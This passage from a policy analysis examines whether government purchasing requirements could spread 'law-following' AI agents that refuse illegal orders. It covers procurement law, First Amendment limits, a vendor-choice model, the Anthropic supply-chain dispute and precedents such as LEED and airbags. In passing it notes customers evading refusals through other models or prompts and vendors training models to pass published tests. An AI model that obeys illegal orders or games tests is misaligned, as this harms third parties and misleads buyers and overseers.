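Since 1994, federal law has required agencies to buy commercial products where practicable instead of commissioning their own. Agencies should describe their needs so that commercial products can meet them. As far as practicable, contracts for these products should contain only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that match customary commercial practice.

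Vendors can enforce parts of this preference for commercial products in court. In 2016 the software company Palantir challenged an Army plan to pay for developing a new intelligence system. In 2018 the Federal Circuit upheld an order stopping the purchase because the Army had not properly considered whether existing commercial software could meet its needs.

A promise that an agent will refuse illegal orders is not a customary commercial term. AI companies usually sell access on standard terms and limit their liability for what the model does. An executive order could justify an unusual clause, but only if the president had authority to issue the order, and the president's authority under the Procurement Act is disputed.

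In its comments on GSA's June draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, objected on practical grounds to a duty on contractors to keep improving how they detect problems such as bias and illegal content. It explained that most contractors cannot change the base model they resell. If GSA enforced the duty literally, these contractors would have to maintain a separate government variant of every commercial model.

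The group's members had an interest in lighter duties, but the technical point is correct for models that run on another company's servers. Many contractors therefore could not comply with a law-following clause that prescribed how to train the model.

Testing the finished agent causes less difficulty. If the ordinary commercial version passes, the vendor doesn't have to change anything. If it fails, the vendor may be able to fix it by adding a filter or a tool that refers doubtful orders to a lawyer. Federal law still treats a product as commercial after minor modifications for the government, and these additions would probably count as minor, though it would be harder to argue that a separately trained model does.

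Since resellers have little leverage over the leading model companies, the Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the companies directly and publish a list of those it accepts. For a law-following requirement, GSA could test each model once and let contractors choose from the models that pass. The agency would still have to test the finished agent.

ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) raised a different complaint on behalf of smaller companies, warning that contractors might not learn how the government had tested their models for bias until it moved to end their contracts. ACT recognised that companies could train a model to pass a published test, so it asked for a fixed, high-level description of the benchmarks at signing. A law-following test could use the same compromise, with the agency publishing the listed laws, the kinds of pressure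 it applies and the pass mark, but keeping the test cases secret.

Cost also matters to these companies. ACT describes its typical member as a firm with fewer than ten developers and no compliance staff. It cites a Defense Department estimate that a small company would spend more than $100,000 over three years to obtain one kind of cybersecurity certification. If a law-following certificate cost a similar amount, small vendors might leave the market, and a challenger could argue that the requirement restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify. The government could avoid much of this problem by paying for the tests.

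### Conditions on the rest of a vendor's business

The Constitution also limits what the government may demand in return for its money. In 2003 Congress funded organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad and required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected, partly because doing so could make it harder to work with sex workers, some of the people they needed to reach.

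In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that requiring groups to profess opposition to prostitution to receive a grant violated the First Amendment. Congress could choose which activities to fund and forbid the groups to spend its money promoting prostitution, but it could not use the funding to control what they said outside the programme. A group that had to profess the government's belief to receive a grant could not credibly say something else in its privately funded work.

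The case concerned grants, but the Court has also protected government contractors from retaliation for their speech, and a federal judge found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic in this way. The following conditions on an AI vendor move from the purchase to the rest of its business:

| What the vendor must do | First Amendment risk |
|---|---|
| Supply a benefits agent that refuses clearly illegal orders | Low, because the condition describes what the government is buying |
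| Build the same refusals into every agent it sells | Higher, especially for products that mainly produce text |
| Publicly declare that all AI agents should obey the law | Very high, because the vendor must profess a belief |

The condition covering every agent a vendor sells is the hardest to judge. Stopping a payment or deleting a file looks more like conduct than speech, and the 2013 decision gives conduct less protection. But a developer could argue that its choices about what a model will write are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI output. The government could avoid this dispute, and much of the trouble under the Procurement Act, by leaving a vendor's private sales alone. The vendor could then still sell obedient agents to everyone else, as it could under the EU rule that contract conditions must be linked to the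 purchase.

### States as buyers

The Procurement Act does not govern purchases by US states, but federal law can override state rules. Under the market-participant doctrine, federal law generally does not override a state's actions as an ordinary buyer, unless Congress intended it to. The Supreme Court distinguished buying from regulating in two labour cases.

In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin ban on state purchases from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. Each company was banned for three years, whatever it was selling. The Court found that Wisconsin was using its purchases to regulate, because it was punishing violations that Congress had left to a federal agency.

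In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a state authority cleaning up the harbour under court supervision required every contractor on the project to accept a labour agreement that banned strikes for ten years. The Supreme Court allowed this because a private owner might have wanted the same terms to finish a large project on time. The requirement covered only that project and served the authority's interest in getting the work done.

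A state that requires its own benefits agent to pass a refusal test acts much like the authority in Boston, but it looks more like Wisconsin if it refuses to buy anything from a company because one of the company's agents once broke the law for a private customer. The Wisconsin case would apply only if the state's rule intruded on a subject that federal law controls, and no federal statute yet regulates how AI agents respond to illegal orders the way labour law regulates employers.

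California is testing how far a state can go in what it asks of AI vendors. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against harms such as illegal content, bias and violations of civil rights. A vendor could include its agent's refusals among those safeguards, but that explanation would not be a promise that the agent will refuse unlawful orders.

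California can defend the certifications as checks on its own supplier if they cover only the system it is buying. If they extend to a vendor's conduct everywhere, an opponent can argue that the state is regulating the industry. The Government Contractor's description of the order as a regulatory tool would support that argument, though courts would look mainly at what the state requires.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many of those laws but leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on government procurement and use of AI. Congress could still pass a broader bill. As long as that exception holds, a state that wants law-following agents faces fewer legal obstacles to buying them than to requiring them of private companies.

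### The safest form, and what needs a statute

The legally safest federal approach is for the agency that will use a particular AI agent to write a performance standard for it into the solicitation. Any product that met the limits on both error rates would qualify. The agency would record why the task needs such an agent, along with its market research findings. It would not tell the vendor how to train the model or what to sell to other customers. The president could encourage agencies to use such standards, but ordering the same clause for every purchase would carry more legal risk.

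An agency can drop a law-following standard in its next solicitation, and a new president can withdraw the encouragement to use one. Only Congress could impose a lasting duty on agencies whose leaders prefer obedient AI agents. It could extend the duty to national security systems, pay for testers outside the president's control and forbid waivers for clearly illegal acts. It could also give people harmed by an AI agent's illegal acts a right to compensation.

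The drafters would have to mention commercial products expressly, because under a 1994 reform, many new procurement laws do not automatically apply to contracts for them. The council that maintains the FAR can still apply such a law to those contracts, but Congress can ensure that the law applies by referring to the reform and stating that the law covers them.

Congress could also use its power over interstate commerce to regulate the agents that companies sell to private customers, even if those companies never sell to the government. The First Amendment would still apply, so Congress would be safer regulating what agents do than the opinions their developers express.

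## When a vendor would sell the government version to everyone

Unless Congress regulates private AI agents directly, each vendor will decide whether its private customers get a law-following agent. If a government contract requires law-following agents, a vendor can decline the work, keep a separate government edition, or sell one law-following product to everyone. Only the third option extends the requirement's effect to private customers. A vendor will choose it when maintaining two versions would cost more than losing the private customers who want an agent that never refuses.

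### A model of the three choices

Let *G* be the vendor's yearly profit from government sales before it pays to comply, and *k* the yearly cost of complying with the clause. A separate government edition costs *F* a year. If the vendor sells only the law-following product, it loses *L* in commercial profit because some customers want an agent that never refuses, and gains *B* from customers who value a lawful one. Compared with having no government business, the vendor's yearly profit changes as follows:

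- If it declines government work, the change is zero.
- If it keeps separate editions, the change is *G* − *k* − *F*.
- If it sells one product, the change is *G* − *k* − *L* + *B*.

The illustrative figures below are in millions of dollars a year, with *G* set to 500, *k* to 100 and *B* to zero.

| Cost of a separate edition (*F*) | Commercial profit lost with one product (*L*) | Separate editions | One product | Declining | Best choice |
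|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 350 | 200 | 0 | Separate editions |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 0 | One product |
| 450 | 800 | −50 | −400 | 0 | Declining |

A vendor that accepts the clause earns *G* and pays *k* whether it sells one version or two, so neither amount affects how many versions it sells. It prefers one product whenever *L* − *B* is less than *F*. If *G* doubled to 1,000 in the top row, separate editions would still be more profitable, at 850 versus 700. If *G* rose to 700 in the bottom row, the vendor would return to government work, but with a separate edition. This seriously weakens the argument that a government can change the whole market because it buys so much.

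The size of the vendor's commercial business matters more. Suppose a separate government edition costs $100 million a year. A vendor with $10 billion in commercial profit would keep two versions if selling a single product put more than 1% of that profit at risk. A start-up with $50 million in commercial profit cannot lose more than $50 million, so it would sell one product. Small vendors and those that sell mainly to government are therefore the most likely to sell the government version to everyone, and the companies with the most private customers are the least likely.

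### How much government business is worth

Government is a small customer for at least one leading vendor. Anthropic told prospective investors that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its July 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $17 billion, which is almost $200 million a day. At that rate, losing 1% of its revenue would cost the company about $680 million a year.

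GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency. MeriTalk reported a similar offer from Anthropic the following week. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost $191 per user a year, according to a GSA spokesperson in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. GSA estimates that its AI deals have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to such tools. Even if all of them had a $191 subscription, the total would be about $670 million a year. That is a little over 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion in November according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The government's share may grow, because agents that work all day could bring in much more revenue than chatbots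 for staff.

A vendor that charges $1 makes no profit on the sale, so under the model it should decline to sell if compliance costs anything. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably made their offers because they expected paid sales later or valued the government's goodwill. OpenAI's paid sales have started. Its new agreement with GSA gives agencies 50% off usage-based prices for 27 months from October 2026. But agencies do not have to buy a minimum amount, so OpenAI has no guaranteed income to offset the cost of a government edition.

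Some companies may find even the present rules too expensive. Ross Nodurft, who heads a technology trade group, told FedScoop that parts of GSA's final clause could still make it harder for companies to sell to the government. A vendor that leaves usually has competitors ready to replace it. In June, the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). So the government can get law-following agents even if only one or two capable vendors accept the clause, but the vendors that decline can keep selling obedient agents to everyone else.

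### When declining costs more than zero

The model assumes that a vendor can walk away at no cost, but Anthropic could not when it rejected the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term. Besides the order to federal agencies, Defense Secretary Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

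Courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and both rulings could still change on appeal. In August, the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech, and set aside one designation. In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

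If the government can make refusal cost a vendor $100 million, the vendor in the bottom row of the table will no longer decline. It will keep a separate government edition at a loss of $50 million, because selling one product to all customers would cost it $400 million. Punishing vendors could therefore get more law-following agents into government without providing any to private customers. Using such penalties would also require an administration that wants law-following agents as much as the current one wants permissive contracts.

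### Government editions that already exist

Many agencies have bought the commercial product. The GSA spokesperson said the $1 offer covered the "same version of ChatGPT" that agencies could previously buy for $191 per user. If GSA added a law-following clause to such a sale, the vendor would have to change the product for everyone or create a government edition.

Anthropic already has government editions. Claude for Government runs in an environment approved for FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal security review for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, differs from the commercial product in more than security.

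| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General-purpose | Dedicated models for national security users, which refuse less when they handle classified material |
| Monitoring | Anthropic can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Broader restrictions | Allows offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

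Anthropic itself says that Claude Gov models "refuse less," and the other details come from facts the government did not dispute in court. Anthropic could not technically enforce the two bans because it could not see how the department used the model.

A company that gets less than 1% of its revenue from government agencies has therefore found it worthwhile to keep a separate edition, which suggests that *F* is fairly low. Anthropic may have spread much of the cost across its commercial models, and it also hoped for larger contracts. Still, this makes spillover less likely, because a vendor that already runs a government edition can add a law-following requirement to that edition alone.

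The cost of teaching a model to recognise unlawful orders has little effect on this. It falls mostly under *k*, because the vendor needs that research whether it sells one version or two. *F* covers only the added cost of the second version, such as another round of tests at each release and staff to fix faults in both.

### Training or configuration

How much extra work a second version takes depends on what makes the agent refuse to break the law. If the refusals come from a filter or a system prompt, the vendor can turn them on for government customers and leave them off for everyone else. If they come from training that all the vendor's products share, the vendor has to train and test a version without them separately.

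The law firm Ward & Berry warns in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that safety mechanisms trained into a model are difficult to separate or disable cleanly. It was advising contractors, many of whom resell a model they cannot retrain. A developer has more options, as Claude Gov shows.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. If a vendor can adjust refusals this easily for one customer, it has little reason to give all its customers the same refusals.

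The buyer's tests can influence whether a vendor trains refusals into the model or adds them through the system prompt. A vendor could pass a short test with obvious questions by adding a rule to the system prompt, then easily remove it for private customers. A test with deadlines, hidden cases and long conversations is harder to pass that way, since adding rules to the prompt often failed in the toner experiment. Vendors would then have to rely more on training. Strict testing might therefore increase spillover to private customers as well as protect the agency, although a developer could also train a model to stop refusing when a particular setting is on.

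Ownership terms can discourage reuse. According to Fox Rothschild (2026), GSA's March draft would have required a contractor to get written permission before putting an improvement made for the government into its commercial product. MeriTalk reports that the clause now in force still gives the government ownership of custom developments created specifically for it, while vendors keep their underlying models. The clause also bars vendors from training on government data unless the contract allows it. These terms protect public money and private records, but a vendor that trained an agent to refuse illegal orders as part of a government contract might hesitate to use the same training in agents it sells to banks. A law-following clause should expressly let vendors reuse the refusal training in any product, as long as they leave out government data.

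In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled them for all customers, including Americans, until the department lifted the restrictions. Presumably Anthropic could not quickly separate permitted customers from prohibited ones. The restrictions were a legal order rather than a purchase, so the episode is not evidence of the government's power as a customer. But it suggests that a vendor will sometimes apply the strictest rule to everyone when it cannot reliably tell groups of customers apart.

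### What private customers would pay for

The commercial loss *L* is hard to measure, because vendors do not sell agents that differ only in whether they follow the law. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third, after it publicly refused to drop its two military restrictions, so a company can refuse some uses and still grow quickly. But few private customers want autonomous weapons, while many might want an agent that ignores an inconvenient tax rule. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent for the die-roll task, most preferred a dishonest one.

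Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Such customers would mainly be worried about losing access to the product, so the warning is very weak evidence that anyone would pay for lawful behaviour. But customers negotiating terms with an AI vendor could also ask for the results of tests of how its AI responds to unlawful orders.

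Insurers could have a stronger interest. Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry. An insurer worried about such losses might refuse to cover untested agents or offer a discount for tested ones. In a hypothetical case, a company that pays $400,000 a year to insure its agents and gets a 10% discount for a good test result could spend up to $40,000 more a year on a law-following agent and be no worse off. But an insurer would mostly reward agents that avoid expensive claims, so an AI henchman might earn much of the same discount.

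Banks and hospitals risk their licences as well as fines, and their regulators can inspect records. Both would probably value an agent that refuses to break the rules those regulators enforce and keeps a log to prove it. They may care less about laws that protect people outside the business when nobody checks compliance.

Demand from such customers would still produce less spillover than the model implies. A vendor that has built a law-following version for government can also sell it to a bank while still selling an obedient version to other customers, gaining most of *B* without losing *L*. Only the part of *B* that comes from having no obedient product, such as a better reputation or fewer lawsuits, is a reason to sell a single version. Private demand could therefore spread law-following agents to the companies that want them without setting a minimum standard for the whole market.

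### Tests, supply chains and other governments

A purchasing rule can also affect private customers indirectly, most simply through a shared test. If a government publishes how often each agent obeys illegal orders and refuses legal ones, a hospital can use those numbers without hiring its own testers. GSA's clause already relies partly on shared documents. According to Legal 500, it uses a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to define which subcontractor activities it covers. It also lets contractors rely on existing audits and certifications when they check those subcontractors. A law-following test could become another such document, and a private buyer could ask for the results at no extra cost to the vendor.

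Government contractors could also bring the government version into the private sector, because they are private customers themselves. According to Mondaq, the March draft would have covered AI that contractors used in their government work, such as coding assistants. A law-following duty with that reach would have put agents that refuse to break the law in thousands of offices, but GSA's final clause generally excludes contractors' internal use.

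Under the surviving designation of Anthropic, contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but MeriTalk reported in April that they could still use it elsewhere. An engineering firm with military and civilian clients then has to choose between running two AI systems and using one permitted system for everything. It will use one if managing two costs more than the firm gains from the second. Contractors required to use law-following agents on government projects would face the same choice, and some would probably use those agents for private work too.

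Other governments can adopt GSA's contract wording with little effort. GSA's new agreement with OpenAI includes the agency's AI terms and is open to state, local and tribal governments. If GSA added a law-following clause to those terms, a small town buying through the agreement might get the clause along with the discount, without hiring anyone to write one.

Wider adoption by governments would not necessarily help private customers. Suppose four governments each write a different law-following clause, and a vendor needs a separate edition for each at $80 million a year, or $320 million in total. If selling a law-following product to everyone would lose the vendor $200 million in commercial profit, it is better off with one product that satisfies all four clauses. If the governments agree on the same clause, one $80 million edition serves them all, and the vendor can keep selling its obedient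 product to private customers. Common wording makes it easier for governments to get lawful agents, but it can also make a separate government edition cheaper.

An American rule may also discourage vendors from selling one version to everyone. Contractors must tell GSA if someone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, so a vendor that changed its global model to satisfy a European city's clause might have to report the change. The rule only requires disclosure, but a cautious vendor might prefer to confine the change to a European edition.

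### Evidence of reasonable care

Suppose a landlord's AI agent illegally locks a tenant out, and the tenant sues the developer for negligence. The court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. A federal contract clause does not bind a company in its private sales, but the tenant could use it to show that the danger was known and that a workable precaution existed.

Courts can hold a company responsible for omitting such a precaution even if most of its industry omits it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A tenant's lawyer could make the same argument about an agent without refusals, especially if the test results showed that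 agents with refusals worked well and cost little more.

A separate government version would strengthen the tenant's case. In many US states, someone who claims that a product's design is defective must show that the maker could have used a safer one. A developer that already sells a law-following version to the government would struggle to deny that it can build one. It could still argue that private customers have different needs, or that software is not legally a product, a question on which courts disagree. But if its lawyers expect to lose such cases, continuing to sell the obedient version becomes more expensive. This may be the most promising of the indirect routes, because it affects whether the developer sells one version or two. However, it depends on victims finding out what happened and being able to afford to sue.

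### Where lawful behaviour would leak away

Customers who want an obedient agent can look for another supplier, which limits spillover even when selling one product is the best choice for an individual vendor. If four vendors each have an *F* of $300 million and an *L* of $200 million, customers who insist on obedience bring in $800 million a year. When one vendor switches to a single law-following product, its obedient-agent customers move to the other three. Each of those vendors now earns about $267 million from such customers, still less than the $300 million cost of keeping two versions, so another vendor switches. The last two then earn $400 million each and have good reason to keep their obedient products, so customers can still buy an obedient agent after half the vendors have switched.

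A foreign developer with no sales to the governments that use the clause has even less reason to switch. Its *G* is zero, so it would build a single law-following product only if *B* were larger than *k* and *L* combined. Under GSA's clause, contractors must use systems developed and run in the United States as much as possible, so many foreign developers have little chance of winning federal business. They can still sell obedient agents to American companies unless another law forbids it.

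Open-weight models weaken the connection further. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers and train the refusals away. The developer may not know who these users are, and its contract with the government does not bind them. Even a vendor that makes its published model law-following can promise only how the original version behaves.

Customers of closed models can also get around refusals. A company might use a law-following agent for most of its work and send whatever it refuses to a different model. Others may find a setting or prompt that disables the safeguard. If this is easy, *L* is small, because customers who dislike refusals can avoid them without giving up the product. The vendor is then more willing to sell the law-following version to everyone, but that version protects fewer people. The safeguard would still have some value, since many customers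 never change default settings, and a company that deliberately disabled it would find it harder to claim in court that a violation was an accident.

### Whether a permissive term could lower the floor

An any-lawful-use term could spread for the same reason. A vendor that must remove its own restrictions for the government can build a separate permissive edition or loosen the product for everyone. Its loss *L* would come from private customers who want the restrictions, such as a school that does not want its staff to use an agent for surveillance.

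So far, Anthropic's experience suggests that such changes can be limited to a government edition. Claude Gov had looser monitoring and fewer contractual limits, while the commercial version kept its safeguards. The changes were to policies and monitoring as well as the model, and the company could easily keep them from reaching private customers. A reseller would have found it harder to keep the two versions separate under GSA's March draft. Mondaq argued that the draft could force schedule vendors to choose between their commercial AI terms and their government contracts, with 60 days to accept or lose access.

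Permissive changes may also be more popular than law-following ones. Honest customers dislike having legitimate requests refused, so a vendor that trains its shared model to refuse less for the Pentagon might also gain private business. But private customers can misuse the more permissive model, so the vendor has to consider lawsuits and bad publicity.

An any-lawful-use term does not require an agent to obey illegal orders, so extending the government version to other customers would mostly remove limits that go beyond the law. A bank's agent might deny loans without the human review that the vendor's policy used to require. Compliance with the law itself would weaken if vendors trained their shared models to obey any arguably lawful order, to avoid arguments with the government over doubtful cases. GSA removed this pressure from its own clause in June, but the Pentagon's policy remains.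 Pullin and colleagues note that GSA's June licence also covered only commercially available features, which would have let a vendor supply its ordinary product.

The September ruling on Anthropic adds to the pressure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court accepted Anthropic's control over training as a basis for designating it a supply chain risk, and cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. Judge Henderson warned in dissent that a replacement vendor would have to accept the Defense Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

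On that reading, an official could call an agent that refuses illegal orders a supply-chain risk, because its developer deliberately trained it to refuse some tasks. The court did not decide such a case, and Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term was central to the case it did decide. A law-following clause would give a vendor a much better defence, since the government would have asked for those refusals in writing. Without such a clause, a vendor that wants military contracts has a reason to train its models to refuse less, and its private customers may get the same models.

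## What earlier purchasing requirements did to private markets

Governments have often bought products better than the usual ones, partly in the hope that private buyers would follow. Private buyers sometimes did, but a regulation, a label or a change in taste was often influencing them at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much effect the government purchasing had. The best evidence comes from green buildings in California, where some cities adopted a purchasing rule and many similar cities did not.

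### Green buildings in California

LEED is a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings that the US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, launched in 1998. Developers earn points for measures that range from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land, and a building with enough points receives a plaque. In the 2000s, some California cities began to require LEED or a similar standard for new municipal buildings, but most of them imposed no such requirement on private developers. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel 2014) examines whether private developers in those cities then registered more buildings for LEED.

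The cities with a policy were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so their developers might have built more green buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and by the share of local cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. They compared cities only within the same group, which left 26 with a policy and 180 without. After matching, the two sets also looked alike in income, education and solar installations. They excluded seven cities whose rules also covered private buildings, and the state's four largest cities, which had no suitable match.

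Each year under a policy corresponded to about 2.1 more private LEED registrations, close to 30% of the 7.4 that the average city in the matched sample had accumulated by 2008. Private registrations also rose, by about 12%, in cities that had no policy but bordered one that did. A city that likes green buildings might also approve their permits faster, which could explain a rise within its own borders but not in neighbouring cities.

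Matching accounts only for measured differences. If a council adopted its policy because local developers were already turning to green building, the comparison would give the policy too much credit. Simcoe and Toffel checked for this and found that private registrations had not been growing faster in the policy cities beforehand. Growth sped up afterwards, and the change was statistically significant among the larger set of neighbours but not among the 26 cities. This is good evidence of spillover, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

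The policies also seem to have increased the local supply of expertise. Architects, engineers and contractors can take an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals. The number of accredited professionals grew faster in the cities with a policy and in neighbouring cities. In the neighbouring cities, this growth began before the policies took effect, perhaps because professionals had heard the public debate about them.

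Simcoe and Toffel favour an explanation of the spillover in which the policies broke a deadlock between these professionals and developers. Architects were reluctant to study for the exam without clients, and developers were reluctant to plan a LEED building without architects who knew the standard. The city's own projects guaranteed some work, so architects qualified and private developers could then hire them. The response was not strongest in the greenest cities, as it should have been if the policies had worked by telling people that LEED existed. It was also no stronger in small cities, where suppliers had few competitors and cheaper green building should have had the most effect.

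They tested whether each group responds to the other, though they did not test this explanation directly. Policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away gave nearby architects a reason to become accredited, and presumably had no other influence on local developers. Where such policies had increased the number of accredited professionals, private developers registered more buildings. Each private registration also led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

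AI agents come closest to this deadlock in testing. Writing realistic illegal orders and scoring the responses takes specialist lawyers and engineers. Few people will specialise without customers, and a hospital that wants a law-following agent cannot easily have one tested without specialists. A government requirement could create paid work for the first testers, whom private buyers could then hire. It would probably do less to change the agents themselves, because a few large developers build most of the underlying models and do not have to wait for local suppliers.

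Other differences make a large effect less likely for AI agents. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys a small share of the market, the buyer gains little directly, or the standard is already mature. Governments paid for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair, while federal agencies provide perhaps 1% of a leading AI company's revenue. Certified buildings also rented for 3% to 5% more, but nobody has shown that customers will pay more for an agent that refuses to break the law. The third warning does not apply, since a standard for law-following agents would be new.

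Even in California, the spillover fell far short of creating a minimum standard. The average city in the sample had fewer than two private LEED registrations between 2001 and 2008, compared with about 26 nonresidential construction starts between 2003 and 2007. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but most private developers clearly built without LEED. In August 2009 California introduced a statewide green building policy, which regulated private construction directly.

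Simcoe and Toffel also did not measure whether the additional certified buildings saved energy. A law-following certificate could likewise spread without much change in how agents behave. Simcoe and Toffel mention the further risk that suppliers who would have done better without a rule may settle just above its threshold. An AI vendor whose agent refuses 99.9% of clearly illegal orders might let that rate fall if every contract required 99%.

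### Airbags in the federal fleet

General Motors offered airbags on some of its large cars in the mid-1970s and prepared to build more than 100,000 of them. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, reports that the company sold little more than 10,000 and gave up. In the 1980s, GSA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, tried to restart the market by buying 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags for government staff. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put the extra cost at about $1,050 a car, which NHTSA paid.

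In her remarks at the *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole hoped that the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted them, and companies to buy such cars for their own fleets. By November a former head of NHTSA was predicting that Ford would sell airbags to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). Ford did so in the 1987 model year, on the Tempo and its sister model, the Mercury Topaz. Ford's choice of the model the government had bought is the clearest sign in this case that the purchase affected the private market.

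The federal cars also produced a safety record. Carmakers had worried that airbags would fail in a crash or inflate without one. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) covers these cars and 539 police cars that NHTSA had fitted with airbags. The airbags inflated in 167 crashes, in which nobody suffered a severe or critical injury, and inflated without a crash only twice. As GAO had warned, the fleet was too small to show how many lives airbags would save. Federal use of law-following agents could give private buyers a similar record if agencies published the results.

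The private market grew quickly after that. About 1% of new cars sold in the United States had a driver-side airbag in 1987, a quarter had one in 1990, and nearly all did by 1997. But in July 1984, months before Ford delivered the federal cars, Dole had issued a rule requiring automatic crash protection in 10% of each maker's 1987 cars and all of its 1990 cars. In 1991 Congress went further and required airbags for the driver and front passenger in every car built after September 1, 1997, as NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress* describes. Mercedes-Benz was already advertising airbags in the mid-1980s, and surveys showed that car buyers were starting to care much more about safety.

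There is no comparison group to separate these causes, but sales figures give some indication of how much each contributed. The government bought fewer than 7,000 airbag cars in a market of about 10 million a year, and it bought them irregularly. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reports that GSA bought none in 1986 because it could not agree on a price with Ford. GSA then ordered another 1,500 the following year. The federal purchase probably led Ford to start sooner and gave other carmakers some useful evidence, but regulation and private demand account for most of the growth.

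They also brought down the cost. A study for NHTSA estimated that an airbag for the Tempo would add $815 to the car's price if Ford made 25,000 a year, but only $258 if it made 350,000. The government could not have ordered that many alone, because it bought only about 50,000 vehicles of all kinds each year.

Dole's rule allowed carmakers to install automatic seat belts instead of airbags. In 1990 they sold about 6 million cars with automatic belts and 2.3 million with airbags, although many drivers hated the automatic belts, which gave no more protection than a fastened ordinary belt. A loosely worded law-following requirement could similarly lead vendors to add a crude filter that blocks anything resembling a legal problem, and private customers who had tried it would then reject law-following agents altogether.

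An airbag protects the person who buys the car, but an agent's refusals mostly protect other people, as pollution controls do. Abeles notes that in 1999 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped counting changes made only to meet air quality standards as improvements in a car's quality, because such changes do not benefit the individual driver. Carmakers installed pollution controls on every car because the law required it, not because customers asked for them.

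### Energy-saving computers

In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency introduced Energy Star, a label for computers and monitors that switch to a low-power mode when idle. The next year the White House (1993) gave agencies 180 days to ensure that all the personal computers, monitors and printers they bought met the label's requirements, unless the agency head granted an exception. The preamble to the order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), describes the government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment, able to greatly speed up the move to energy-efficient equipment.

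The order evidently changed what federal buyers looked for. According to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, managers who bought federal computers had traditionally concentrated on performance and their agency's mission, not on energy. The label also became common on computers for private customers during the 1990s. It is impossible to tell how much of that was due to the order, because it applied to the whole federal government at once and manufacturers sold the same machines to everyone. The label also predated the order, and manufacturers had already developed much of the technology to extend laptop battery life.

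Manufacturers did not keep a separate government edition, and they had little reason to. The low-power mode cost them little and reduced the customer's electricity bill, and anyone who found it annoying could switch it off. An AI vendor could likewise sell private customers an agent that refuses to break the law, let them switch the refusals off, and lose hardly any business. But users who want an agent to break the law would be the first to do so.

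### Encryption with a government setting

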